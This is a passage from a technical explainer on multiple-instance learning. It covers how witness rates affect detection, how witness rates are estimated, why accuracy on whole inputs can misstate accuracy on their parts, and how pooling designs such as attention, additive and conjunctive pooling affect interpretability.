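Ordinary training on guessed labels did better than ItS2CLR at the highest witness rate and worse at the lower ones, where more of the guesses were presumably wrong. But even the network trained on true tile labels fell to 0.880, so missing labels explain only part of the decline. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the witness rate, because deleting tumor tiles left the networks with fewer examples of tumor to learn from, and deleting healthy tiles made the bags smaller.

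In *SLAM-AGS* (2025), Acerbis, Chatterjee and colleagues studied both labelling bags and finding witnesses. They made bags of 1,000 bone-marrow cells, with lymphocytes as the normal cells and seven rarer types as the abnormal ones. Their method trains a network to represent all cells from negative bags similarly and to tell cells from positive bags apart from one another.

The method's F1 score for labelling bags was 97 at a witness rate of 10 percent and 96 at 5 percent, but only 57 at 1 percent and 66 at 0.5 percent. (F1 combines precision with the share of positive bags found, and 100 is perfect.) The score of 66 was the best of any method at that rate, but half of the test bags were positive, so calling every bag positive would have scored 67.

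The same models were still somewhat able to find witnesses. The researchers ranked the cells in each positive bag and counted how many of the abnormal ones were in the top 400. The method put 62 to 65 percent of them there at all four witness rates, compared with the 40 percent expected from a random ranking. This suggests that the pooling step lost information that the network had about single cells, as Acerbis and colleagues also concluded. However, there were only six test bags, and the results varied considerably across the five training runs. The ranking also would not save a reviewer much work. At a witness rate of 0.5 percent, she would look through 400 cells to find about three of the five abnormal ones.

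Chatterjee and colleagues tested the same collection of cells at witness rates as low as 0.05 percent. They trained on ten bags, five of which contained abnormal cells, and then ranked a pool of 7,873 normal cells and a varying number of abnormal ones. The table shows the average number of abnormal cells in the top 400.

| Witness rate in training | Abnormal cells in pool | Expected by chance | Copied bag labels | Negative bags only | True cell labels |
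|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 396 | 19 | 121 | 49 | 223 |
| 5% | 198 | 10 | 39 | 24 | 84 |
| 1% | 40 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| 0.5% | 20 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 |

Copying bag labels onto cells worked well when the share of abnormal cells was 9 percent, but hardly better than chance when it was 1 percent. ItS2CLR, which had performed best at low rates on Camelyon16, found 7.7 abnormal cells at 5 percent and 1.0 at 1 percent, both below chance. It had only ten bags to train on, far less data than on Camelyon16. At 0.1 percent and below, the pool held at most four abnormal cells, and every method found fewer than one on average.

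The "negative bags only" column shows results for DSVDD, a method that trains only on the cells in negative bags. A network learns to map those cells close to a single point, and each new cell's score is its distance from that point. DSVDD found about 2.6 times as many abnormal cells as chance at every rate in the table. The result was stable partly because DSVDD trained on the same five normal bags each time.

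However, an unusual cell may be benign. Chatterjee and colleagues also tested the methods on oral cancer slides, where nobody knew which cells were malignant. A cytologist and a cytotechnologist looked at each method's 100 highest-scoring cells from each of four malignant slides and marked the suspicious ones. Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that DSVDD was the most consistent method, but copying bag labels produced more marks in total. The cytologist marked 40 cells for copying bag labels and 31 for DSVDD, and the cytotechnologist marked 150 and 137. The large gap between the two experts shows how uncertain the right answer was. On healthy slides, the models also often picked out cells that looked worrying to the experts but were benign.

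### When more witnesses make things worse

A higher witness rate, meaning a larger share of decisive parts, does not always make those parts easier to find. In *Multi-Instance Causal Representation Learning for Instance Label Prediction and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built bags of small clothing pictures. A bag was positive if it contained the target item, such as a dress, and each of ten items served as the target in turn. They varied the number of target pictures per bag and measured how well several methods found those pictures.

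More targets sometimes led to worse results for two standard neural networks, one that uses the highest instance score and one that uses a weighted average. Results were measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which rises with the share of targets even for random guessing, so a drop is stronger evidence of worse performance than a drop in AUC would be. The researchers' own method, CausalMIL, did better than both networks throughout. It is designed to separate the features that make a picture one of a dress from those that pictures share because they are in the same bag.

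Zhang and colleagues point out that the two networks treat instances as independent, but the experiments with letters suggest another explanation. Carbonneau and colleagues found that methods trained to label bags could learn one of the three positive letters and ignore the others, since one recognized witness is enough to label a bag correctly. Additional witnesses then add to the number that such a model misses. (Witnesses can also hide each other when an investigator deletes them one at a time.)

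### Estimating the witness rate without instance labels

Anyone who knows the witness rate, the share of decisive parts, can calculate a detector's precision from its error rates, and some learning methods require the rate as an input. But published estimates can differ widely for the same data. Carbonneau and colleagues found that estimates for the musk molecules of Dietterich and colleagues ranged from 82 to 100 percent for the smaller set and from 23 to 90 percent for the larger one. Checking these estimates would require knowing which shapes of the molecules bind.

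Statisticians call this kind of problem mixture proportion estimation. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, who list multiple-instance learning among its uses, write it as

F = (1 − κ)G + κH.

For bags, F is the distribution of instances in positive bags, G is the distribution of witnesses, and H is the distribution of negative instances. The share of negative instances in positive bags is κ, so the witness rate is 1 − κ. Positive bags provide samples from F and negative bags provide samples from H, but there are no separate samples from G.

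Without a further assumption, many values of κ fit the data equally well, as *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) explains. Suppose that 10 percent of the passages in responsive documents are witnesses. The same documents would also be consistent with a share of 50 percent, if four fifths of those witnesses looked just like irrelevant passages.

The data do determine the largest possible κ, which is the lowest value of f(x)/h(x), where f and h are the densities of F and H. Suppose one-line replies make up 20 percent of passages in other documents and 18 percent in responsive ones, and no other kind of passage has a lower ratio. Then κ is at most 18/20, or 0.9, because if ordinary irrelevant passages made up more than 90 percent of the passages in responsive documents, they alone would push the share of one-line replies above 18 percent. The witness rate is therefore at least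 10 percent.

The rate is exactly 10 percent only if G is *irreducible* with respect to H, which means that no part of G is a copy of H. In the example, one-line replies must never be witnesses. G and H may still overlap. According to *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013), two bell curves that overlap everywhere meet the condition if their means differ and the negatives are spread at least as widely as the witnesses, because almost every instance far enough out on one side is then negative.

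If a share β of the witnesses looks exactly like a sample of negatives, the estimate is the true witness rate multiplied by 1 − β. Suppose 10 percent of passages are responsive, but the people who approved the payment wrote so blandly that the measured features of half of those passages match those of ordinary ones. The estimate would then be 5 percent.

Irreducibility and gamma both concern how often the same kind of instance occurs in positive and negative bags. Gamma depends on the negative instances most concentrated in positive bags, such as the finance footer, while the estimate of the witness rate depends on the instances most concentrated in negative bags, such as the one-line replies.

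The estimate also requires negative instances to follow the same distribution in both kinds of bag. If some bags are negative, this condition guarantees that gamma is above zero, but gamma can be above zero without it. Suppose finance footers are so common among the irrelevant passages in responsive documents that only 10 percent of those passages are one-line replies, instead of 20 percent. If the true witness rate is 10 percent, the ratio falls to 0.9 × 10/20 = 0.45, and the estimated witness rate is 55 percent.

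Carbonneau and colleagues suspect a similar error in a well-known set of animal photographs, for which estimates of the share of witnesses range from 38 to 100 percent. A program that seems to recognize foxes may be recognizing forest instead, and the forest segments would then count as witnesses.

Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto (2026) write in *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* that irreducibility generally cannot be tested from the unlabelled mixtures. They propose recovering the components from a different property, that some pair of measurements is statistically independent within each component. Researchers can at least use new data to check whether a proposed component has this property. However, the method needs several mixtures with different proportions of the components, and further conditions that guarantee a unique answer.

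Zhu and colleagues show that a few instance labels can replace the assumption of irreducibility. If s is the share of negatives among instances of one kind in positive bags, then κ is s times f(x)/h(x) for that kind. In the bland-approvals example, this ratio is 0.95 for one-line replies. A lawyer would only need to read enough of these replies in responsive documents to find that about 94.7 percent are irrelevant, and 0.947 × 0.95 gives the correct κ of 0.9.

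Even when all the assumptions hold, a low witness rate takes far more data to estimate than a high one. Suppose passages are independent and the lawyer already knows to count one-line replies. If the witness rate is 10 percent, about 20,000 passages from each kind of document give a standard error of 2 percentage points, a fifth of the rate. If the witness rate is 0.5 percent, she would need about 8 million passages from each kind to get a standard error of a fifth of the rate.

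## Does accuracy on whole inputs show that a model finds the right parts?

A model that labels 95 percent of the company's documents correctly may still fail to recognize responsive passages, even though under the OR rule a document's label depends only on whether it contains one. *Instance-level accuracy versus bag-level accuracy in multi-instance learning* (Vanwinckelen, Tragante do Ó and colleagues, 2016) examined whether accuracy on whole inputs implies accuracy on their parts and found that it often does not. Vanwinckelen's doctoral thesis, *Towards Declarative Statistical Inference* (2017), gives a longer account of the same work.

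### Perfect and imperfect models

The inference does hold for a perfect model. A model that labels every possible bag correctly must also label single-instance bags correctly. The label of such a bag is the label of its instance, so the model also classifies every instance correctly.

Even a perfect test score doesn't meet the "every possible bag" condition if some kinds of instance always appear together in the test set, like the forks and spoons.

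For an imperfect model, the link between the two kinds of accuracy depends on how the instances are arranged in bags. Let TP be the share of positive instances that the model labels positive, and TN the share of negative instances that it labels negative. If a share q of all instances is positive, the model's instance-level accuracy is

q × TP + (1 − q) × TN.

To get from instances to bags, Vanwinckelen assumes that the model's errors are independent and that it calls a bag positive when it calls at least one instance positive. It then labels a negative bag of n instances correctly only if it is right about all of them, which has probability

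TN^n.

It gets a positive bag wrong only if it calls every instance negative. If the bag has n negative and p positive instances, the model must be right about all the negatives and wrong about all the positives, so the probability of a correct label is

1 − TN^n (1 − TP)^p.

Because the number of instances appears as an exponent, a model that judges individual passages equally well in two collections can have very different bag-level accuracy on them. With TN at 0.99, it correctly clears 90 percent of irrelevant documents with ten passages, but only 37 percent of those with a hundred.

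Accuracy on instances and accuracy on bags can move in opposite directions. For example, suppose a model has a true positive rate of 0.4 and a true negative rate of 0.6 on instances, and each bag holds five instances. If all instances are negative, the model labels 60 percent of instances and 8 percent of bags correctly. If all are positive, it labels 40 percent of instances and 92 percent of bags correctly, because flagging one of the five instances is enough to label the bag positive.

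Vanwinckelen uses two models to show that the better model on instances (the parts) can be the worse one on bags (the whole inputs). Model A labels most instances positive, with a true negative rate of 0.2 and a true positive rate of 0.9. Model B labels fewer of them positive, with a true negative rate of 0.7 and a true positive rate of 0.2. The models are compared on two arrangements of the data, both with one instance in seven positive and half of the bags positive. In the first, each negative bag has five instances, and each positive bag has one positive and one negative instance. In the second, each negative bag has a single instance, and each positive bag has one positive and five negative instances.

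| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Instance-level accuracy | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Bag-level accuracy, first arrangement | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Bag-level accuracy, second arrangement | 0.60 | 0.78 |

The instances are the same in both arrangements, and so is each model's accuracy on them. But A would do better on bags in the first arrangement, and B would do better in the second. Both models are very poor, and in the first arrangement a coin toss would do better than either, so the example proves only that such reversals are possible.

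### How errors cancel inside a bag

Most of Model B's success on positive bags in the second arrangement is accidental, even though its score looks respectable. The model misses the witness 80 percent of the time, but with five negative instances in the bag, it has an 83 percent chance of wrongly flagging at least one of them. As a result, it labels 87 percent of positive bags correctly, but in about 77 percent of those it has missed the witness and flagged only negative instances. In the lawyer's case, the model would be scored as correct on a document even though it missed the passage about the payment and flagged a greeting.

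Missing a witness also doesn't make the bag's label wrong if the model finds another witness in the same bag. But a single false alarm in a negative bag does make its label wrong. Cheplygina, Tax and Loog (2014), in *On Classification with Bags, Groups and Sets*, conclude from this asymmetry that the best bag classifier is often not the best instance classifier. They add that bag size has a similar effect. A two-passage email and a two-hundred-passage report count equally in a test on documents, but the report counts a hundred times as much in a test on passages.

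The asymmetry matters for good models too, because it changes how high the cut-off for flagging a passage should be. Suppose documents have ten passages, half of the documents are responsive, and each responsive document has five witnesses. A model scores every passage. The scores of witnesses and of other passages are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and witnesses score 2 higher on average. The table compares the cut-offs that maximize accuracy on passages and on documents.

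| Cut-off chosen for | False alarms among negatives | Witnesses found | Accuracy on passages | Accuracy on documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 6% | 67% | 87% | 77% |
| Documents | 1% | 38% | 84% | 91% |

Both rows describe the same model with the same scores. Tuning it for documents raises its accuracy on documents by 14 percentage points, but the model then misses more than 60% of the witnesses. That may be acceptable to a company that only has to decide which documents to hand over, but a lawyer who relies on the highlighted passages to prepare for trial would be worse off.

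### An experiment with 14 learning methods

To see how often the two measures disagree in practice, Vanwinckelen trained 14 methods on bag labels and tested them on both bags and instances. She used three groups of data with known instance labels:

- 25 data sets of photographs, one for each of 25 target objects, with every picture divided into 31 or 32 segments
- 20 data sets of newsgroup posts, with about 40 posts in a bag and an average witness rate of 3.6 percent
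- 27 data sets made by grouping cases from ordinary data sets, on subjects such as spam and diabetes, into bags of 2 to 10 (the originals came from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine, known as UCI)

For each data set, she compared every pair of methods and estimated the probability that the one with the higher bag-level accuracy also had the higher instance-level accuracy. This probability would be 50 percent if the two measures were unrelated and 100 percent if they always ranked the methods the same way.

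On the photographs, the result depended heavily on the target object. The 95 percent confidence interval was 77 to 91 percent for a smiley-face doll and 27 to 47 percent for a dirty running shoe. For the shoe, then, the worse bag classifier was more often the better instance classifier. These intervals are probably too narrow, because each of the 14 methods appears in 13 of the 91 pairs and the pairs are therefore not independent.

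Agreement was much worse on the photographs when Vanwinckelen used AUC, which measures ranking, instead of accuracy. She reports intervals for 24 of the objects, of which six lie entirely below 50 percent and three lie entirely above it. The lowest, for a box of fabric softener, runs from 15 to 32 percent. On the newsgroup and UCI data, every interval for AUC lies above 50 percent, and the highest run from 86 to 97 percent.

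She also shows complete rankings of the methods for three data sets in each group. The table gives the range of correlations between the bag and instance rankings, where 1 means the rankings are identical and −1 means they are reversed.

| Data | Ranked by accuracy | Ranked by AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.79 to 0.84 | −0.56 to −0.41 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.46 to 0.82 |
| UCI data | 0.24 to 0.73 | 0.45 to 0.96 |

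The first row is the most surprising because both of its entries describe the same three objects and the same trained models. The methods that did well on pictures mostly did well on segments too when measured by accuracy, but tended to do badly on segments when measured by AUC.

Part of the explanation is that methods built around the OR rule can concentrate on the most positive segment in each picture. One such segment is enough to rank the picture correctly, so giving the object's other segments high scores does little to improve the ranking. For one of the three objects, a method called MIDD had the best AUC on pictures, 0.97, but only 0.57 on segments, close to guessing. It missed many positive segments, but this lowered its segment accuracy only slightly, because most segments are negative and it labeled nearly all of those correctly.

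One unusual method, Citation-kNN, also explains part of the negative correlations. It labels a bag by comparing it with similar training bags. It had the best AUC on segments for all three objects, but its AUC on pictures was between 0.26 and 0.31, far worse than guessing. Recalculating the three correlations without it shrinks them from −0.41, −0.56 and −0.43 to about −0.28, −0.45 and −0.29. They are still negative, but 13 methods are too few to say much about the strength of the relationship.

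Two methods differed even more sharply on the newsgroup data. On posts about Microsoft Windows, MILR and MISMO both labelled 63 percent of bags correctly, so their accuracy on bags could not distinguish them. But MILR labelled 98.8 percent of single posts correctly, and MISMO only 8.8 percent. MISMO classifies a bag by its overall similarity to the training bags, and when applied to single posts it apparently labelled nearly all of them positive.

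However, only about 2 percent of the posts were positive, so a model that called every post negative would have scored about 98 percent, close to MILR's 98.8 percent, without finding a single witness. Instance-level accuracy, almost as much as bag-level accuracy, can be high even when a model fails to find the right parts. For this reason, Vanwinckelen suggests AUC, or an average of TP and TN, when witnesses are rare.

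### Why benchmarks rarely reveal the problem

Dietterich and colleagues wrote in 1997 that they wanted to approximate the function that labels a molecule's shapes. The binding shapes were unknown, so they measured success on whole molecules. This may also have been a reasonable measure, because a chemist who wants to know whether a new molecule smells of musk needs only the molecule's label.

According to Vanwinckelen, later researchers kept the original test more consistently than the original goal. Many papers described the format of the training data carefully but left it unclear whether the task was to label bags or instances. As evaluation on bags became standard, more authors defined the task as labelling bags. She lists 13 papers from 1997 to 2007 that evaluated their methods on bags, including some that had defined the task as labelling instances.

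Exceptions came mostly from fields where people care about the part itself. Some researchers in image retrieval want to show the user where an object is, and they often report a "success rate". The model selects one instance in each bag it classifies as positive, and the success rate is the share of positive bags in which it selects a real witness. This is closer to the lawyer's question than either kind of accuracy, because it measures how often the passage the model highlights is responsive. But it also requires instance labels. Some researchers who lacked them judged the results by eye on a small number of pictures.

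Cheplygina and colleagues called in 2014 for a collection of benchmark data sets with instance labels. *Label Stability in Multiple Instance Learning* (2017) still found that only a few studies had checked instance labels against annotations. The shortage of annotated instances is hard to avoid, because people usually use multiple-instance learning when labelling instances would cost too much.

Researchers can get around the shortage by building bags out of instances whose labels they already know. In Vanwinckelen's study, 47 of the 72 data sets were built this way. But their builders drew the negative instances at random, in the same way for positive and negative bags. The bags therefore contain nothing like the finance footer, which is irrelevant but appears mainly in responsive documents. This means the data can't test whether a model does well by learning such a feature, which is one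 of the main reasons bag-level accuracy misleads.

### When bag-level accuracy is a fair guide

Accuracy on bags and accuracy on instances usually rise and fall together. Vanwinckelen simulated 500 problems with random error rates, bag sizes and shares of positive instances, and found a positive correlation between the two. In her experiments, the classifier that was more accurate on bags was also more accurate on instances more often than not. High accuracy on bags is therefore some evidence that a model recognizes the right parts, though the strength of that evidence depends on the bags.

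We can use the formulas to work back from accuracy on documents to accuracy on passages. Suppose each document has ten passages, and a model correctly labels 95 percent of both irrelevant and responsive documents. If errors are independent, TN must be about 0.995, since 0.995 to the tenth power is about 0.95. If each responsive document has exactly one witness, TP must be about 0.95, so the model finds nearly all the responsive passages. But if each responsive document has five witnesses, a TP of only about 0.45 gives the same document-level accuracy.

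This calculation needs separate accuracy figures for positive and negative bags. A single combined figure can result from many pairs of TP and TN, including some in which the model rarely finds a witness.

Accuracy on negative bags is more reliable evidence than accuracy on positive bags, especially when the negative bags are large. If a model flags a slide whenever it flags at least one patch, then to clear 95 percent of healthy slides with 1,000 patches each, it can wrongly flag only about one healthy patch in 20,000. Accuracy on positive slides is much weaker evidence of how many witnesses the model misses. Newer networks can also miss many witnesses. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) reports that TransMIL flagged almost no healthy patches on Camelyon16 but matched the outlines of the tumors poorly.

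Bag-level accuracy is therefore most informative when positive bags have few witnesses, the model is very accurate on both positive and negative bags, and it combines its predictions for instances by something like the OR rule. The last condition excludes methods such as MISMO, whose label for a bag need not follow from its labels for the instances. When every bag has one instance, bag-level and instance-level accuracy are the same.

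Doran and Ray proved a guarantee from instances to bags that holds whether or not a model's errors are independent. The reasoning from bags to instances depends on the errors being independent and on false alarms being equally common in positive and negative bags. Suppose the finance footer appears in 95 percent of responsive documents and 5 percent of the others. A model that flags only the footer labels 95 percent of each kind correctly. If each document has ten passages and each responsive one has a single witness, the calculation above would imply that this model finds 95 percent of the witnesses, when it actually finds none.

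Even accuracy on passages would not look alarming. If half of the documents are responsive, the model labels 90 percent of all passages correctly, because it correctly leaves most of them unflagged. But its success rate is zero, which a lawyer would probably notice after reading the highlighted passage in a few documents.

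## Which model designs let the decisive part be read off?

A lawyer can check highlighted passages only if the model produces them, and many designs do not. A neural network for multiple-instance learning first turns each passage into a list of numbers, its *features*. It must then both pool and classify the passages, and *Synthetic Data Reveals Generalization Gaps in Correlated Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) sorts designs by which step comes first. Some models combine all the features into one summary and classify the summary. Others score each passage and then combine the scores.

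*SEA-Net* (2026) presents a design for classifying time series, treating each point in time as an instance, and explains why the order of pooling and classifying matters. If a model pools the points first, it has no prediction for any single point. If it classifies each point first, the scores that make up its prediction also show which points the prediction came from.

### Five kinds of pooling

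Jang and Kwon (2024), in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, distinguish five kinds of pooling. To compare them, take a document with three passages: a greeting, a note about a meeting, and a passage about the disputed payment. Let the features of passage i be a single number h_i, equal to 0, 2 and 4 for the three passages, and let the classifier g square whatever number it receives. (Real models have hundreds of features and learn the classifier.)

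Three of the designs also use *attention*. A small network gives each passage a raw score u_i, and the model turns the raw scores into weights that add up to 1:

a_i = exp(u_i) / Σ_j exp(u_j).

Suppose exp(u_i) is 1 for the greeting, 1 for the meeting and 2 for the payment. The weights are then 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The table shows each design's output and, where possible, how much of it comes from each passage.

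| Pooling | Output | Greeting | Meeting | Payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | (1/n) Σ g(h_i) | 0 | 1.33 | 5.33 | 6.67 |
| Embedding | g((1/n) Σ h_i) | – | – | – | 4 |
| Attention | g(Σ a_i h_i) | – | – | – | 6.25 |
| Additive | Σ g(a_i h_i) | 0 | 0.25 | 4 | 4.25 |
| Conjunctive | Σ a_i g(h_i) | 0 | 1 | 8 | 9 |

Instance pooling can also use the highest score instead of the average, which would give 16.

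With embedding or attention pooling, the output can't be split into one part per passage, because some of it comes from the product of two passages. With embedding pooling, the output is the square of (0 + 2 + 4)/3, which expands to 0.44 from the meeting alone, 1.78 from the payment alone, and 1.78 from the product of the two. Attention pooling has a similar product term, which contributes 2 of its 6.25. Additive pooling classifies each weighted passage separately, so the product term disappears and the output falls to 4.25.

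Even when the output splits into one part per passage, a passage's part may depend on the other passages. Deleting the greeting, whose only feature is zero, changes the remaining weights to 1/3 and 2/3. The payment's part then rises from 4 to 7.1 under additive pooling and from 8 to 10.7 under conjunctive pooling, although its text is unchanged. In conjunctive pooling, the classifier still gives the payment passage a score of 16, and only the weight on that score changes. In additive pooling, the weight is applied before the classifier scores the passage, so the score changes too. If the model outputs only the highest score, deleting the greeting has no effect.

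### Attention weights as explanations

Attention pooling became popular after 2018, partly because it seemed to explain itself. Researchers in pathology colored each slide by its attention weights and treated the bright areas as the reason for the diagnosis. Javed, Juyal and colleagues (2022), in *Additive MIL*, listed four problems with this practice:

- A high weight means only that later steps may need the patch. A model may attend to healthy tissue in a malignant slide for contrast, while a patch with a low weight can still matter.
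- The weights do not distinguish evidence for a diagnosis from evidence against it, such as benign tissue that resembles cancer.
- If there are several possible diagnoses, the weights do not show which one a patch supports.
- Two patches with moderate weights may be decisive together.

In the three-passage document, the greeting and the meeting have the same weight, but the greeting adds nothing to the weighted sum. Later work mostly takes these problems as given. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) repeats the point about patches with low weights. In *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*, Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025) did not consider attention a faithful explanation, so they built a model around concepts that people can recognize.

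Javed and colleagues proposed additive pooling as a remedy. Each patch gets a positive or negative score for each diagnosis, and the model adds these scores together before converting the total to a probability. This does not seem to reduce accuracy on slides. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LadderMIL*, compared many designs on the lymph-node slides of Camelyon16, using features from a large pathology model. Additive pooling had a slide-level AUC of 0.980, compared with 0.943 for standard attention pooling. Early, Cheung and colleagues (2023), in *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning*, replaced plain averaging of features with four other kinds of pooling, three of which classify each point separately. On artificial web-traffic data, average accuracy rose from 85.0 to 87.4 percent.

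The scores show which parts of the input the model relied on, and these may be only some of the relevant parts. In one class of the web-traffic data, the researchers planted a "cutoff" that lasted for a stretch of time. Their best model mainly marked the start and end of the cutoff, although the whole stretch was part of the planted signal.

Javed and colleagues also claim to prove that additive scores are proportional to Shapley values, a standard way of dividing credit for a joint result. Jang and Kwon reply that the proof treats a patch's attention-weighted features as if they depended only on that patch, even though the attention weight also depends on the rest of the slide.

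In the three-passage document, if the attention weights stay fixed, dropping the payment passage from the sum lowers the additive output from 4.25 to 0.25. The fall of 4 is exactly the passage's score, and it would be the same whichever other passages were present, so the Shapley value would be 4 too. But if the passage is deleted from the document and the model is run again, the greeting and the meeting each get a weight of 0.5, and the output is 1, a fall of only 3.25. Additive scores therefore describe the arithmetic of one run exactly, but they do not predict how the output changes when a passage is deleted from the document.

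Conjunctive pooling has the same problem. In the second run, its output would fall by 7, from 9 to 2, although the payment's score was 8. In both designs, the discrepancy comes from making the weights add up to 1. Early and colleagues instead compute each weight only from its own time point's features. If those features describe only that point, its additive score also depends only on that point, apart from division by the number of points. In that case, Jang and Kwon's objection no longer applies.

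### Which designs can learn to label instances?

Jang and Kwon's larger question is which designs can learn to label instances, given that they can learn to label bags. By their definition, a design can do so if, with high probability, it comes close to the lowest achievable expected error on bags and on each instance, whatever distribution the data follow. When instances may depend on each other, they require that

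R_bag = Σ α_i R_i,

where R_bag and R_i are the lowest achievable errors for the bag and for instance i, and the weights α_i lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

They derive a simpler test from this. Let H_i be the set of rules that label instance i from its own features, and let A_i be the set of extra rules that a design makes available by using anything outside the instance. The design passes only if A_i is a subset of H_i. For passage 4, this means that outside information must not let the model label it in a way that its own features would not allow.

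Embedding pooling fails because its classifier works on a summary of the whole bag. Attention and additive pooling fail because, before classifying the features, they multiply them by weights that depend on the whole bag. Instance and conjunctive pooling pass, but Jang and Kwon argue that instance pooling, which has no weights, cannot learn the labels of bags whose instances depend on each other. So conjunctive pooling is the only one of the five that they consider learnable for all kinds of bags.

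A model can still fail the test because of how it computes features. A recurrent network reads the passages in order and carries information forward, so its features for passage 10 also reflect passages 1 to 9. A positional encoding adds numbers that mark a passage's position in the document, so the same words have different features at the top and at the bottom. Early and colleagues, who introduced conjunctive pooling, added positional encodings to the features, so their model fails. Jang and Kwon recommend using positions only to compute the attention weights.

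On the web-traffic data, conjunctive pooling without positions scored 0.676 for how well it ranked the planted points, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Adding positional encodings to the features that the classifier uses lowered the score to 0.642, while adding them only to the features that determine the weights raised it to 0.727. With a recurrent network, these last two scores were 0.523 and 0.714.

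Their main experiment used bags of ten handwritten digits. A bag's label was 1 if it contained both a 3 and a 5, 2 if it contained a 1 but no 7, 3 if it contained both a 1 and a 7, and 0 otherwise. The table shows average AUC over ten training runs.

| Model | Pooling | AUC on bags | AUC on instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention MIL | Attention | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Loss-Attention | Attention | 0.96 | 0.80 |
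| SA-AbMILP | Attention, after mixing instances | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| TransMIL | Attention, after mixing instances | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Additive MIL | Additive | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Conjunctive MIL | Conjunctive | 0.95 | 0.95 |

TransMIL was the best model on bags and the worst on instances, where it did little better than guessing. When the researchers made the attention weights more equal, additive pooling's AUC on instances rose from 0.77 to 0.85. This fits their account, because with equal weights a passage's additive score depends only on its own features and the size of the bag.

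### How far does the argument hold?

The experiments are stronger evidence than the proofs. For bags whose instances depend on each other, the proof uses the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which limits how far a quantity is likely to differ from its average. The limit depends on constants c_i, which must bound how much each step can change the quantity. Jang and Kwon instead set c_i to the average error, which they take to be about zero, and constants near zero would justify almost any limit. The theorem favoring conjunctive pooling depends on the condition that this proof is meant to establish.

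Their definition of instance error also differs from what a lawyer would want. It pairs each instance with the label of its bag, not with a label of its own. Suppose again that 97 of 100 finance footers come from responsive documents. The rule with the lowest error by this definition calls the footer responsive. A model could therefore meet the definition perfectly and still highlight the wrong passage. Nor can any kind of pooling tell forks from spoons that always appear together. (In the digit experiment, Jang and Kwon did compare the models' predictions with labels for single digits.)

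Conjunctive pooling also cannot fully represent one of the rules in that experiment. Suppose a bag holds eight digits, none of them 1, 3 or 5, and all images of the same digit are identical. Under the rule, adding two 3s should give the label 0, adding two 5s should also give 0, and adding one of each should give 1. In conjunctive pooling, each digit adds a fixed amount to the lead of label 1 over label 0, up to a positive scaling of the whole sum that cannot change which label is ahead. A 3 and a 5 therefore add the average of what two 3s and two 5s add, so if neither of those pairs puts label 1 ahead, the mixed pair can't either. The model can't label all three bags correctly, though it can still do well on most bags.

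A design that is "not learnable" may still work well on particular data, because the term means only that success is not guaranteed for every distribution. In *Rethinking Multiple-Instance Learning from Feature Space to Probability Space*, Du, Mao and colleagues (2025) trained attention pooling on bags of 64 images, about 8 percent of which were key instances, then tested it on single images. It labelled 81 percent of simple clothing pictures correctly. On CIFAR-10, a set of color photographs in ten classes, it did no better than random guessing when the network that computes the features was trained along with the rest of the model, but it labelled 70 percent correctly with features from a fixed network.

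The pooling was the same in all three cases, so the difference came from the data and the training of the features. Du and colleagues then based the attention weights on each image's estimated class probabilities instead of its features, and trained the network to label altered copies of an image consistently. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 88.6 percent, compared with 92.1 percent for a network trained on the true label of every image.

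Perhaps the most serious objection is that whether an instance matters can depend on its context. A passage that reads "go ahead as we agreed" may be responsive only because an earlier passage describes the payment. A model that scores it without the earlier passage lacks the information it needs. In Jang and Kwon's data, a 1 is evidence for label 2 or label 3 depending on whether the bag also contains a 7.

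*CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) tested several designs on bags that are positive if they contain two consecutive digits between 0 and 4. A 2 is evidence for a positive label only if the bag also has a 1 or a 3. The first column of figures gives the AUC on bags. The second shows how well each model's scores picked out the supporting digits, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. Both are out of 100.

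| Model | AUC on bags | Finding supporting digits |
|---|---|---|
| Additive MIL | 81.0 | 66.7 |
| Attention pooling | 85.7 | 76.9 |
| TransMIL | 94.6 | 81.5 |
| CAR-MIL | 94.1 | 85.7 |

Here TransMIL beat additive pooling on both measures, the opposite of Jang and Kwon's result for instances. The scores on supporting digits varied by about 7 points between training runs, so the exact gap is uncertain. The results may also depend on how the scores are extracted. TransMIL has no built-in prediction for single digits, so Chraki and colleagues obtained one by tracing attention weights back through its layers. An AUC of 0.54 on instances therefore reflects both TransMIL and the method used to extract its scores.

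### When the evidence is something missing

All of these methods assume that the decisive part is somewhere in the input. *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning* (Raff and Holt, 2023) showed that many popular designs can label an input positive because something is absent from it, which the OR rule forbids.

Raff and Holt built artificial bags from lists of 16 random numbers. Every bag contains background instances centered on zero. Positive bags also contain one to four witnesses, which differ from the background in their average or their spread. In training, each negative bag contains an easily recognized "poison" instance with values close to −10. A model can therefore label the training bags either by finding the witnesses or by calling every bag positive unless it contains the poison. In the test bags, Raff and Holt moved the poison to the positive bags. This should make no difference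 under the OR rule, because the witnesses are still there. A model fails if its AUC is above 0.5 in training and below 0.5 in the test.

Four of the five most popular designs had an AUC of 1.000 in training and 0.000 in the test because they had learned to rely entirely on the poison's absence. The fifth, a Hopfield network, hardly learned anything, with a training AUC of 0.495. Two less common models passed. One was mi-Net, which outputs the highest instance score, and the other was CausalMIL, Zhang and colleagues' method, which separates instance features from features shared across a bag.

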